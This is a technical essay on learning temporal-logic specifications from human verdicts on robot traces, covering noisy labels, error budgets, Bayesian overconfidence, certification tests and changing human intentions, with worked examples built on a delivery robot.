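| Method | Share of errors allowed | Original labels: timeouts / seconds / size | Flipped labels: timeouts / seconds / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0 | 36 / 293 / 3.76 | 124 / 781 / 5.96 |
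| MaxSAT | 0.1% | 47 / 357 / 3.47 | 130 / 801 / 4.89 |
| MaxSAT | 5% | 27 / 218 / 2.86 | 87 / 549 / 2.95 |
| MaxSAT | 10% | 26 / 212 / 2.59 | 40 / 276 / 2.54 |
| Decision tree, loose splits | 5% | 7 / 75 / 30.91 | 38 / 282 / 56.55 |

Letting the learner misclassify up to 10% of the traces cut the timeouts on flipped labels from 124 to 40. A limit of 0.1%, which permits no errors in a set of fewer than 1,000 traces, was slower than an exact fit. Learning trees was fast, but their average size was 57, and a person could hardly check a specification that large. Stricter splits reduced the average size to 7 but increased the timeouts to 85.

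The table doesn't show whether any method found the formula that generated the traces. Every learned formula meets its threshold on the given labels by construction, and Gaglione and colleagues don't report how often the methods recovered the original. The sizes suggest that they often didn't, since nine of the twelve generating formulas have a size of at least 5 by the paper's measure, while the formulas learned at a 10% allowance average about 2.5. This may be partly due to the traces. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, point out that a much smaller formula than the one that generated them can often separate random traces.

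On real data, a slightly larger formula can reduce errors only modestly but take far longer to find. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) used the method to learn signal temporal logic formulas from 300 recorded traces of a robot that pushes objects. For one of the robot's strategies, a formula of size 2 misclassified 58 traces and took 37 seconds to find. A formula of size 3 misclassified 47 and took 38 minutes.

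### A faster search, and traces that may be wrong

Scarlet, an algorithm by Raha and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of a smallest formula to gain speed. It generates simple formulas that describe events in a fixed order, then joins the most promising ones with "and" and "or". It ranks them by dividing the number of correctly classified traces by the square root of the formula's size plus one. The noisy mode changes only the acceptance test, allowing a formula to misclassify up to a share ε of the traces.

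On 256 samples of 50 to 2,000 traces, with error allowances of 1%, 5% and 10%, Scarlet was clearly faster than the MaxSAT method. Raha and colleagues report no accuracy figures for these runs and don't describe flipping any labels, so the comparison may show only how quickly each program runs when errors are permitted. Scarlet also leaves out "until" and doesn't nest "eventually" and "always" inside each other. Of the five candidates in the running example, only A and B fit those limits.

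*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the recorded trace as well as in its label. The method groups each trace with all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most a set number of facts. A formula counts as right about a group if it gives the labelled verdict on at least one trace in it, and it may be wrong about a share κ of the groups.

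This method applies the misreading model from earlier to learning, and on short traces it accepts far too many formulas. If one fact per trace can be changed in the running example, C can explain the "no" to the idle trace t3, because the person may have mistakenly seen a pickup. But A can also explain the "no" to t4 (p,d,p) and to t6, because the person may have missed the delivery. All five candidates fit all six answers, even D, which contradicts four of them as recorded. The answers therefore no longer distinguish between the candidates, and a preference for small formulas would pick A.

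Fahim and colleagues tested the method on a heating and cooling system whose intended rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. They altered one fact within part of each trace and set κ to 25%. In three of four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and omits the temperature condition. In the fourth, it returned a convoluted formula with five operators. The method took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, while a MaxSAT learner given the same hint about which facts the formula must mention took at most 2.3 seconds.

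Fahim and colleagues also tried six common patterns, with κ between 14% and 25%, and say that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five. That seems generous, since it returned x₀ for F x₀ and ¬x₀ for G ¬x₀, and neither returned formula has a temporal operator. None of the ten results in the two experiments was equivalent to the intended formula. They were often closer to it than the MaxSAT learners' results, but Fahim and colleagues judged this by inspection and leave a proper distance measure to future work.

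### When the learner chooses the traces

All these methods receive a fixed set of labelled traces. If those traces are a random sample, the share that a formula misclassifies estimates its error rate on similar traces. An active learner picks traces because candidates disagree on them, so the share depends on which traces it chose. Suppose the person misjudges only t3. C then contradicts one of the six answers (17%) if the learner asks about every trace, but one of three (33%) if it asks only about t3, t4 and t6, the traces that separate A from C. A learner with κ at 20% would keep C in the first case and delete it in the second, even though the person made the same mistake in both.

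Shares are also too coarse for a short session. With κ at 5%, a formula can't contradict any answer until the twentieth, and a typical run of Roy and Huang's learner ends after about 16. With κ at 10%, a wrong first answer excludes C until the tenth answer, when one error in ten is within the budget. The learner therefore has to keep counting contradictions for excluded formulas, so that they can return. This isn't necessary with a fixed k, because the counts never go down.

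Any budget lengthens the questioning, because the learner can drop a rival only after it contradicts k + 1 answers. If the person makes no mistakes and the learner asks about t1, t3 and then t4, C is the only candidate left after three answers with a budget of one, compared with two answers in the hard version space. If the person wrongly rejects t3, the learner needs a fourth question, about t6.

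Allowing for a few wrong answers may add only a modest number of questions when the class of formulas is large. If the verdicts of 5.1 million formulas were coin tosses, about 78 formulas would agree with all of the first 16 answers by chance, about 1,300 would disagree with at most one, and about 10,700 would disagree with at most two. Bringing the expected number below one would take 23 answers with an error budget of zero, 28 with a budget of one, and 32 with a budget of two. These figures are optimistic because real formulas resemble each other much more than coin tosses do. In the worst case, by the same counting argument as in Roy and Huang's theorem, N groups of equivalent formulas can take up to (k + 1)(N − 1) + k questions with a budget of k, provided that the learner can always find a new trace to separate two of them. The learner can't do this for C and C′, which differ on only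 one trace.

An active learner has one advantage over methods that use fixed data. The formula d contradicts only one of the six answers because none of them concerns a robot that idles first and delivers later. A learner that notices this can ask about several such traces, until d has contradicted as many answers as its budget allows.

### Choosing the budget without knowing the error rate

For a short session, the expected error rate is far too low a value for κ. If each of 16 answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a κ of 10% allows one error, but the person makes more than one in 49% of sessions. To keep the intended formula 95% of the time, the learner needs the budgets in this table.

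| Error rate | Errors to allow in 16 answers | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 6% |
| 5% | 2 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 | 25% |
| 20% | 6 | 38% |

The margin needed above the expected error rate shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 traces and a 5% error rate, an allowance of 7% would almost always be enough. Short sessions need a proportionally larger margin, but allowing more errors means the learner has to ask more questions, and the person can make more errors in answering them. The learner should therefore choose k, the number of errors it allows, based on the total number of questions it expects to ask.

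If nobody can guess the error rate, the learner can start with k at zero and raise it whenever no candidate is left. This finds C among A to D, but with E in the class, k stays at zero because E fits every answer. Listing the smallest formula for each number of errors is safer. For the five candidates, the list is E with no errors, C with one and A with two, and a designer can see that a single answer accounts for three nodes of E. The learner could then ask more about the traces on which the listed formulas differ.

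There seems to be no published test of an active temporal-logic learner with an error budget. According to *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of the field, almost all learners based on constraint solvers could potentially be relaxed the way Gaglione and colleagues relaxed theirs. This would include Camacho and McIlraith's active learner. But with a budget of k errors, that learner may propose the same wrong formula up to k + 1 times, because the formula stays within the budget until more than k examples contradict it.

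Roy and Huang's learner would need a similar correction. It scans its pool of traces in a fixed order, which never repeats a question in a hard version space. With a budget, two formulas that disagree on a trace can both remain after the person answers, so the learner would show the person the idle robot again. Someone who rejects it every time would use up C's whole budget because of a single misconception, so the learner would have to skip traces it has already asked about.

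## When does a learner become confident in the wrong formula?

A probabilistic learner never deletes the intended formula, but it can still assign almost all of its probability to another one. This can happen because answers are wrong, because the assumed error rate is too low, because the candidates don't include the intended formula, or because the learner never queries the traces that would correct it. The last two can happen even when every answer is right.

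### Wrong answers on the traces that count

Suppose the learner assumes the same error rate a, below ½, for every answer. By the earlier update rule, only the traces on which the intended formula and a rival differ can change the odds between them. After r right and w wrong answers on those traces,

odds of the rival = prior odds × ((1 − a)/a)^(w − r).

The learner therefore shifts its belief from the intended formula to the rival when wrong answers outnumber right ones on the traces that separate the two. The assumed error rate a affects only how fast this happens, because (1 − a)/a is greater than 1 for any a below ½. A person who is accurate overall can still cause this shift if their few errors fall on those traces.

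Formula C says that every pickup has a delivery with it or after it. Formula E also requires at least one delivery, so the two differ only on idle traces. A prior that halves with each additional node makes C 8 times as likely as E before any answers. The table shows what happens when the person wants C but rejects t3 and then idle traces of two and three steps.

| Idle traces rejected | E against C, assuming 2% errors | Assuming 10% | Assuming 20% |
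|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 49 to 8 | 9 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 2,401 to 8 | 81 to 8 | 16 to 8 |
| 3 | 117,649 to 8 | 729 to 8 | 64 to 8 |

At an assumed rate of 10%, E is barely ahead after the original six answers. Two more answers make it 99% likely compared with C. (A, the shortest formula, is nearly as probable as either of them after six answers. But the person judges the traces that separate A from E correctly, so a few more questions would deal with it.)

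If a cautious designer assumes a 40% error rate for idle traces, E still overtakes C, but later, at the sixth rejection.

Active questioning makes this worse, because a learner has to ask about idle robots to decide between C and E. With random five-step traces, an idle robot would appear in about one question in a thousand, and C would probably keep its lead of 8 to 1. The learner would then favor the right formula, but only because it had not asked about idle robots.

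### Is the person mistaken, or do they want E?

If errors are independent slips, the learner is right to switch to E. At a 10% error rate, someone who wants C would reject three idle traces in a row only 0.1% of the time, while someone who wants E would do so 73% of the time. Wanting E is also reasonable, since a person may well mean to rule out a robot that never delivers anything.

But someone who wants C and always assumes an idle robot is broken would give the same three answers. More verdicts on idle traces can't distinguish these two people, so the learner is wrong to report 99% certainty.

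Adding a second copy of C that answers no to every idle trace, like the one suggested for EC², prevents the false certainty. Suppose the learner gives a 10% chance that someone who wants C will reject every idle trace, apart from slips. C's 8 shares of the prior then split into 7.2 for people who only make slips and 0.8 for people who reject idle traces consistently, while E still has 1. Three rejections reduce the 7.2 shares to almost nothing relative to E, but the ratio of E to the second copy stays at 1 to 0.8. E's probability is then 55%, and further rejections cannot raise it above 56%.

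That answer better reflects what the learner knows. But if the person does want E, the learner will stay just as undecided and will need another kind of evidence to finish.

### An error rate that is too low

A learner can become overconfident even when the person answering has no misconception and only makes random errors. Suppose two equally likely formulas remain, the person makes independent errors 10% of the time, and the learner can keep finding traces that separate the formulas. The learner stops when one formula reaches 99% probability. If it assumes an error rate of 1%, a single answer gives odds of 99 to 1, so it stops after one answer, and the formula to which it assigns 99% probability is wrong 10% of the time.

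| Assumed error rate | Lead needed to claim 99% | Average number of answers | How often the learner is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 answer | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5% | 2 answers | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 10% (correct) | 3 answers | 3.7 | 0.14% |
| 20% | 4 answers | 5.0 | 0.02% |

A learner that assumes twice the true rate of wrong answers needs about one extra answer per decision, while one that assumes a tenth of the true rate is wrong ten times as often as its stated error rate implies. Overestimating the rate is therefore safer, as Nowak's result on the assumed rate also implies.

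A low assumed error rate does harm by triggering the stopping rule too early. If the learner kept asking, right answers would outnumber wrong ones and it would eventually favor the intended formula, whatever rate it assumed. More questions would therefore correct this kind of overconfidence, although they caused the overconfidence in the case of C and E.

### When the intended formula isn't a candidate

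Bayes' rule distributes belief among the available hypotheses even if all of them are wrong. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions belief is eventually confined to a subset of the hypotheses. If the model is correct, that subset contains only the true hypothesis. Otherwise it may contain several, and belief need not settle on any of them. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) state that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source of the data. This divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data. For a learner that assumes a single error rate, these hypotheses are the formulas that contradict the smallest share of answers in the long run.

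But the share depends on which questions the learner asks. Suppose the person wants C and always answers correctly, while the learner considers only A ("a delivery happens") and B ("some pickup has a delivery with it or after it"). A and B disagree only on traces that contain a delivery and where every delivery comes before any pickup. If no pickup follows, as in t1 (d), C accepts the trace, so A is right. If a pickup follows, as in t6 (d,p), C rejects the trace, so B is right.

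There are 17 traces of up to three steps that separate A from B. A is right on 11 of them and B on the other six. A learner that assumes a 10% error rate and asks about each trace once ends with odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of A. The result is reversed with five-step traces, because B is right on 49 of the 80 that separate the two formulas. So a preference for short or long traces determines which wrong formula the learner believes, even though a programmer might have chosen it just to save time.

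If the learner instead chooses between t1 and t6 with equal probability each time, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9 at random. The odds never settle, which is consistent with Berk's result. But a learner that stops at 95% confidence will stop after four answers on average, and it will then be 98.8% confident in a wrong formula.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended Berk's result to learners that choose their own actions, which here are questions. They prove that, however the learner chooses its actions, its belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when each action is weighted by how often the learner has taken it. Because the choices also depend on the belief, each can keep changing the other, and the paper gives examples in which even the action frequencies never settle. Fudenberg,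 Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, had earlier worked out the long-run behaviour completely for a learner that considers just two possibilities, both false.

Esponda and colleagues' theorem also covers the person who rejects every idle trace. C is among the candidates, but "C with occasional slips" wrongly describes how this person answers, so the learner still has no true hypothesis. Applying the theorem to specifications calls for caution because its proof assumes a finite set of actions, such as a fixed pool of traces, and it describes what happens as the number of questions grows without end, while a session with a person may end after 16 answers.

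### What narrow questions hide

The learner that considers only A and B could easily have discovered that both are wrong, because they agree with each other and disagree with C on 262 of the 1,024 five-step traces, about a quarter. But a verdict on any of these traces wouldn't help it choose between A and B, so a learner that asks only questions that help it choose never asks about them.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies the same effect in models that predict numbers. It gives the example of a learner that fits a straight line to data from a curve. If the data come from only one part of the range, the line fits that part but misses badly elsewhere, whereas a learner that allows for the right kind of curve avoids this problem. In the paper's simulations, the bias from selective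 questioning grew as the assumed model got further from the truth, and shrank when the learner assumed noisier observations. This is another reason to choose a high estimate of the error rate, although for A and B a higher rate would only delay the false certainty.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) argue in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model harms an active learner twice, because the learner uses it both to interpret data and to choose them. Their remedy favours questions that are informative and resemble the cases the learner will meet later. It also favours data that counteract the model's error. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing questions only for their informativeness. Verdicts on traces are a different kind of data, but it is easy to make the questions more like later cases by including some ordinary traces.

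### Certain and wrong without a single error

The same failure occurred in simulations by Shah and colleagues, where nobody made a mistake. The learner that saw only demonstrations was about as sure of its beliefs as the one that asked questions, but further from the true formula. Both started from two correct demonstrations and then received one to six more executions, and the gap in accuracy widened with more executions.

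In the table-setting example, suppose the person requires only the bowl but always puts the plate down first. The learner initially gives a 30% probability to a stricter formula that requires the plate to come first. Under the doubling rule, eight demonstrations raise that probability to 99%, even though all eight are correct and none distinguishes the stricter formula from the one that requires only the bowl. Under the simpler update used for verdicts, the probability would have stayed at 30%. One execution with the bowl and no plate would have corrected the learner, but a person who always uses a plate will never demonstrate it.

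### Testing the final formula on fresh traces

To catch a wrong result, Roy and Huang add an optional certification test. The learner fixes its final formula, draws fresh traces at random from a stated distribution and asks the person about each. One disagreement fails the formula. If the formula passes P tests, then with confidence 1 − δ it is wrong on at most a share ln(1/δ)/P of such traces. This is because a formula wrong on more than a share ε of traces passes all P tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^P, which is below e^(−εP). Setting e^(−εP) equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/P. For example, a formula that passes 60 tests is wrong on at most 5% of such traces, with 95% confidence.

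On free traces, 30 tests caught 38 of the 44 wrong formulas, and 60 tests caught all of them. In the simulated environments, 60 tests caught only 3 of 135. With 300 tests, the procedure caught all 15 failures in the rooms with a locked door, but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the taxi world.

The test performed as the theorem guarantees. The incorrect formulas that passed were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random executions, and 300 tests detect an error that rare less than half the time. Whether a 0.2% error rate is acceptable depends on what happens in those executions.

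All the verdicts in these experiments were correct. When a person gives the verdicts, the test measures agreement with their answers, which may differ from what they want. Suppose the test traces have at least one step and five on average, and each step is equally likely to be idle, a pickup, a delivery or both. About one trace in 16 is then idle throughout. If the person wants C but rejects every such trace, E always passes all 60 tests and C fails in 98% of sessions.

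### A test that tolerates errors

Ordinary slips are enough to make the strict test reject a correct formula. If 5% of answers are wrong, a correct formula passes 60 tests with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6%. If a learner with a hard version space then adds the disagreeing verdict to its sample, it permanently eliminates the correct formula.

A better test allows some disagreements. Let e be the person's error rate and ε the share of traces on which the formula is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the person and the formula disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

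ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e = e + ε(1 − 2e).

When 5% of the human's answers are wrong (e = 5%), a perfect formula conflicts with those answers on 5% of traces, and a formula that is wrong on 10% of traces conflicts with them on 14%. To tell the two formulas apart, the designer needs to choose how many traces to test and how many disagreements to allow. The smallest test that passes the perfect formula at least 95% of the time and the wrong one at most 5% of the time uses 109 traces and allows up to nine disagreements.

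| Formula wrong on | Expected disagreement | Passes 60 tests, none allowed | Passes 60 tests, 6 allowed | Passes 109 tests, 9 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 4.6% | 97% | 95% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 66% | 41% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.01% | 25% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 23% | under 0.01% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

With perfect answers, 29 tests would give a 95% chance of catching the formula that is wrong on 10% of traces. A 5% error rate raises that to 109 tests, nearly four times as many. The general sampling bound that Ye and colleagues use to measure the distance between automata would require 911 traces to estimate a disagreement rate to within 4.5 points, half the gap between 5% and 14%. Even 109 answers is about seven times as many as Roy and Huang's learner needs to find a formula.

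The test also depends on knowing e. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect formula fails the 109-trace test in two sessions out of three. Fresh traces alone can't be used to distinguish a slightly wrong formula and a careful person from a perfect formula and a careless person, because a disagreement rate of 14% fits both equally well.

### Other warning signs

A learner can estimate the person's error rate by repeating questions. Near the end, it shows again some traces the person has already judged, and it doesn't use the second verdicts to choose a formula. If slips are independent, two or more of 16 repeated verdicts would change in 81% of sessions when the true error rate is 10%, but in only 4% when it is 1%. If the true rate is 10%, 16 extra answers would therefore usually show that the learner's assumed rate of 1% is too low. Repeats would not detect a mistake the person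 makes both times, such as rejecting the idle robot, and someone who remembers their earlier verdicts will look more reliable than they are.

The learner could also estimate the error rate without extra questions by keeping a probability for each combination of a formula and a rate. This works when the leading formula is correct, because the answers that contradict it are then the person's errors. It can also reveal that the correct formula is missing, if the learner asks some ordinary questions. On 30 random five-step traces, correct answers would contradict A about nine times, compared with the three expected from a 10% error rate.

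With C and E, however, the estimated error rate moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the rates 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% start out equally likely, for an average of 9%. After the eight answers that include three rejected idle traces, E is consistent with all of them and is favored over C by about 80 to 1. The estimated error rate has then fallen to about 5%, even though the person made three mistakes in eight answers.

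Of these checks, only showing the person what the formula implies can catch such a misconception, because the others just collect more verdicts of the same kind. Whether it does depends on which consequences the person sees. At the end of the table-setting study, for example, 11 people saw correct test runs that gave no sign that the robot's top-ranked formula was wrong. The robot had planned those runs to satisfy as many of its likely formulas as possible, so they were poorly suited to exposing a rule that was too strict.

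Showing the person what the formula forbids would reveal more. For E, the learner could explain that a robot that waits all day has failed, even on a day with no parcels. Someone who rejected t3 because the robot looked lazy might then take back the verdict, while someone who does want a delivery every day would confirm it. To find such a consequence, the learner could compare its leading formula with a simpler one that contradicts only a few more answers, and describe a situation in which they differ. The explanation should describe the situation rather than the formula, because people often misread temporal logic. However, the question would be somewhat leading, and a person eager to seem consistent may defend their first answer instead of reconsidering it.

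## What if the person changes their mind or gives answers that cannot all be true?

Someone who takes back an answer after hearing what it implies may have noticed a mistake, or may have decided only then what they want. The methods described so far assume that the intended formula stays the same throughout the session, and most also assume that it is in the hypothesis class. When either assumption fails, the learner can get contradictory answers from a person who has made no mistakes.

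### Four explanations for one contradiction

Suppose the person rejects the idle trace t3 early in the session and accepts it half an hour later. The first answer may have been a slip. The person may also have changed their mind, first wanting a delivery every day (E) and later wanting only that the robot deliver whatever it picks up (C). Or they may never have thought about idle robots until the learner showed them one, so their first answer was close to a guess.

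The wish may also depend on something the trace leaves out. Someone who accepts an idle robot only when no parcels are waiting can accept t3 one time and reject it another, and be right both times. No formula over p and d can express that wish, because p and d record pickups and deliveries but not waiting parcels.

| What happened | Answers it leaves | Easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | one stray answer, which the person would probably reverse | a change of mind near the end of the session |
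| A changed intention | early answers fit one formula, later ones another | an intention that was still forming |
| An intention formed while answering | early answers about some kinds of trace vary, later ones are steady | errors that become rarer with practice |
| A wish outside the class | conflicts about one kind of trace that never stop | frequent slips on hard traces |

These patterns appear only if the learner asks about similar traces at different times, which an efficient learner seldom does. Suppose it asks about each of the six traces once, starting with t3, and the person answers "no" to t3 and answers the rest as C predicts. The person may want E, or may want C and have answered t3 wrongly. They may also have wanted E during the first question and C ever since, or may have been undecided when they saw t3. As before, all six answers fit E, so the learner reports E in every case.

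### How often do people revise their criteria?

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in what a person means by a category while labelling examples of it. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that when nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, an expert's two sets of labels agreed on 81.7% of the pages on average.

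Independent slips at a rate of 10% would produce almost the same agreement, 82%, so the agreement rate alone isn't evidence that anyone's concept changed. But if the errors were only slips, about as many labels should change from yes to no as from no to yes. A test of this symmetry found a significant imbalance for six of the nine experts, which suggests that their concept had shifted. The rate of self-contradiction isn't unusual. *Consistency is Key* (2025) reports that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

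People can also change their criteria within one sitting. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded the output of a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by rejecting any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

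A temporal learner would have trouble if the person changed their requirement from "all" to "most". C requires every pickup to have a delivery at the same time or later, but no LTLf formula can require this of most pickups in traces of arbitrary length, because that would take unbounded counting. Someone who relaxes C in this way now wants something outside the hypothesis class.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such drift is genuine or a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. This question is harder to avoid in active learning, because the learner chooses what people see. For example, a person who judges three idle robots in a row may start to care more about idleness.

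The mix of good and bad examples can also affect a person's answers. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who look for rare targets often report too few of them, but can also start to count doubtful cases as targets. Feedback on their accuracy influences which happens. A person who teaches a learner gets no such feedback, since nobody else knows what they want. They might therefore start to call doubtful traces bad if bad traces became rare, for instance in a final test on random traces. The effect is probably small, since the shift without feedback was weak and not statistically significant in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images.

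Some systems deliberately help people decide what they want. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for defining image categories such as "healthy food". The team built it after interviewing five content-moderation experts who refined their own definitions by looking at borderline images. The system first splits the category into parts. It then shows images that are borderline under the current definition, such as a salad in a creamy sauce, and revises the definition to fit the user's labels and comments. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1, a measure of accuracy, than an automatic method that split up the category without the user's help, and over 3% higher than when users refined the category by hand.

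These scores measure how well a classifier matches the user's labels, so they don't show whether other borderline images would have led the user to a different concept. The method also picks each new definition by its score on all the labels so far. If the user's concept has changed, outdated labels still count as much as new ones.

### Letting old answers fade

A learner can allow for drift by giving old answers less influence. Before each question, it mixes its current belief with the prior,

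new probability(φ) = (1 − s) × current probability(φ) + s × prior(φ),

and then updates on the answer as usual. This is the correct calculation for a person who, before each question, has a probability s of drawing their wish afresh from the prior.

Suppose two formulas are equally likely at first, the error rate is 10%, and the person gives ten answers in a row that fit the first formula and contradict the second. Without drift, the odds for the first formula are then 9¹⁰ to 1, about 3.5 billion to 1. If the person then switches to the second formula, the odds return to even only after ten contrary answers. With drift at s = 0.05, the same ten initial answers give odds of only 312 to 1, and two contrary answers are enough to put the second formula ahead.

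| Switching probability s | First formula after ten agreeing answers | After 1 contrary answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 79% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 47% | 9% | 2% |

However, a mistaken answer now does far more damage. If the person hasn't changed their mind but gives one wrong answer, belief in the right formula falls from 99.7% to 79% at s = 0.05. Two mistakes in a row put the wrong formula ahead, and at a 10% error rate, 13% of sessions with 16 answers contain at least one such pair. Belief in the first formula also never exceeds 99.7%, however many answers agree with it, so a learner that stops at 99.9% would never finish.

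With two equally likely formulas, half of the fresh draws give the same formula as before, so s = 0.05 means a 2.5% chance of a real change between one question and the next. Over 16 questions, the chance of at least one change is about one in three. That rate may be reasonable for someone who is still working out what they want, but it is probably too high for someone who has already settled on a rule.

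Two contrary answers are enough only because the second formula gets half of the redistributed belief. If the prior is spread evenly over 5.1 million formulas, each gets a tiny share, and it takes about nine answers that distinguish the new intention from the old one before the two are equally probable. A designer who expects people to move to similar formulas could redistribute belief among those instead of over the whole class.

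### Newest answers and repeated questions

Another way to follow a changing wish is to keep only the newest answer for each trace, as in the "most recent" rule of Ferreira and colleagues. This has no effect until the learner asks about the same trace again. Suppose the person first wants A ("a delivery happens"), so they reject t3 and accept t6 (d,p). They then switch to C, reject t4 (p,d,p) and accept t1. A contradicts one of these four answers and C contradicts two, so the learner ranks the outdated A highest among A to D. Forgetting at s = 0.05 narrows the gap, but A still leads C by 75% to 23%, because A and C disagree on only one trace asked about since the change, t4.

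If the learner now repeats t3 and t6, the person answers "yes" to t3 and "no" to t6. The newest answers to all four traces then fit only candidate C. But this rule doesn't reduce the chance of a slip.

A learner can also repeat an early question to check whether the person's wish has changed. With s = 0.05 and two formulas, there is a 27% chance that the person's wish at the sixteenth question differs from their wish at the first. If the learner then repeats the first question, the chance rises to 63% if the answer is the opposite and falls to 7% if it is the same. If the person reverses their answer on another early trace as well, the chance rises from 63% to 88%.

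These figures assume that people judge the repeated trace afresh. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A person who does this hides a real change of mind. The learner could reduce the pressure to be consistent by telling people that they may revise earlier verdicts. Several participants in that study went back and changed their grades.

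Kulesza and colleagues' structured labelling makes such revisions easier. People sort the examples within "yes" and "no" into groups they name themselves, and they can later move, merge or split the groups. According to Amershi, people revised their labels significantly more often with this tool and labelled more consistently. For the delivery robot, a group called "idle days" would let someone change every verdict on idle traces at once.

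### Learning from comparisons as well as verdicts

People who are unsure where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable may still know which of two traces is better. In the method by Shah and colleagues (not the group whose robot set tables), the learner can ask the person to judge one trace or compare two. When comparing, the person may answer that one trace is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't be compared.

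The method links the two kinds of question by assuming that preferences respect acceptability. If the person prefers x to y, the learner deletes every formula that accepts y and rejects x. If they answer "equally good", it deletes every formula that accepts only one of the two traces, and if they answer "can't compare", it deletes nothing.

If the person wants C, a single comparison can be enough to identify it. If they prefer the idle day t3 to t4, on which the robot leaves a parcel undelivered, the learner deletes A, B and D, which all accept t4 and reject t3. If they say that the two days are about equally good, the learner deletes all four candidates, because each accepts one day and rejects the other. A person could easily say this without meaning to rule out every candidate.

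To pick a question, the learner takes two remaining candidates and finds two to four traces that tell them apart. From these it selects the verdict question and the comparison that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. To choose between the two questions, it uses

loss = (cost of this question / cost of the dearer kind) × (candidates left / candidates now).

The designer sets the costs. One rule scores each question by its worst-case loss, ignoring the possibility of a "can't compare" answer. Another uses the average loss of earlier questions of the same kind. Each rule turns its scores into probabilities, so that questions with lower loss are more likely to be picked. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option works best, gradually relies more on the more successful rule.

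Shah and colleagues tested this on automata with simulated teachers. In one task, a robot crossing a grid had to learn that after touching water it must dry off before recharging. Each time the cost of a verdict doubled, the learner asked for fewer verdicts and more comparisons, adding about two comparisons on average for each verdict saved. They also used the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark for automata learners. The table gives averages for four of them when a verdict costs eight times as much as a comparison. The total costs are calculated from the published averages and leave out equivalence queries, which both learners used equally often.

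| Language | Verdicts only | Total cost | Verdicts + comparisons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 58 | 2.7 + 15.9 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 133 | 6.8 + 84.3 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 91 | 4.2 + 9.1 | 43 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 150 | 12.2 + 78.7 | 176 |

For languages 4 and 7, the mixed method cost more than verdicts alone at every cost ratio tested. The loss formula may be part of the reason. At a ratio of eight, it favours a comparison that eliminates no candidates (a loss of 1/8) over a verdict that eliminates half of them (a loss of 1/2).

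### Removing answers that contradict each other

Shah and colleagues explain in an appendix how the learner can handle two kinds of contradiction. Preferences may form a cycle, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A preference may also conflict with verdicts, as when someone prefers t4 to t3 but accepts t3 and rejects t4.

If the learner stores the preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each trace to the one the person prefers, it can find both kinds of conflict in one pass through the graph. To learn an automaton, it gives all the answers to a SAT solver. If no automaton of the current size fits, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of answers that cannot all be true of an automaton of that size. The learner either drops those answers and continues, or alerts the person, who can correct them before it continues.

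A core doesn't show which of its answers is wrong. In the conflict over t3 and t4, the core contains two verdicts and one preference, so dropping all three discards two correct answers along with the wrong one.

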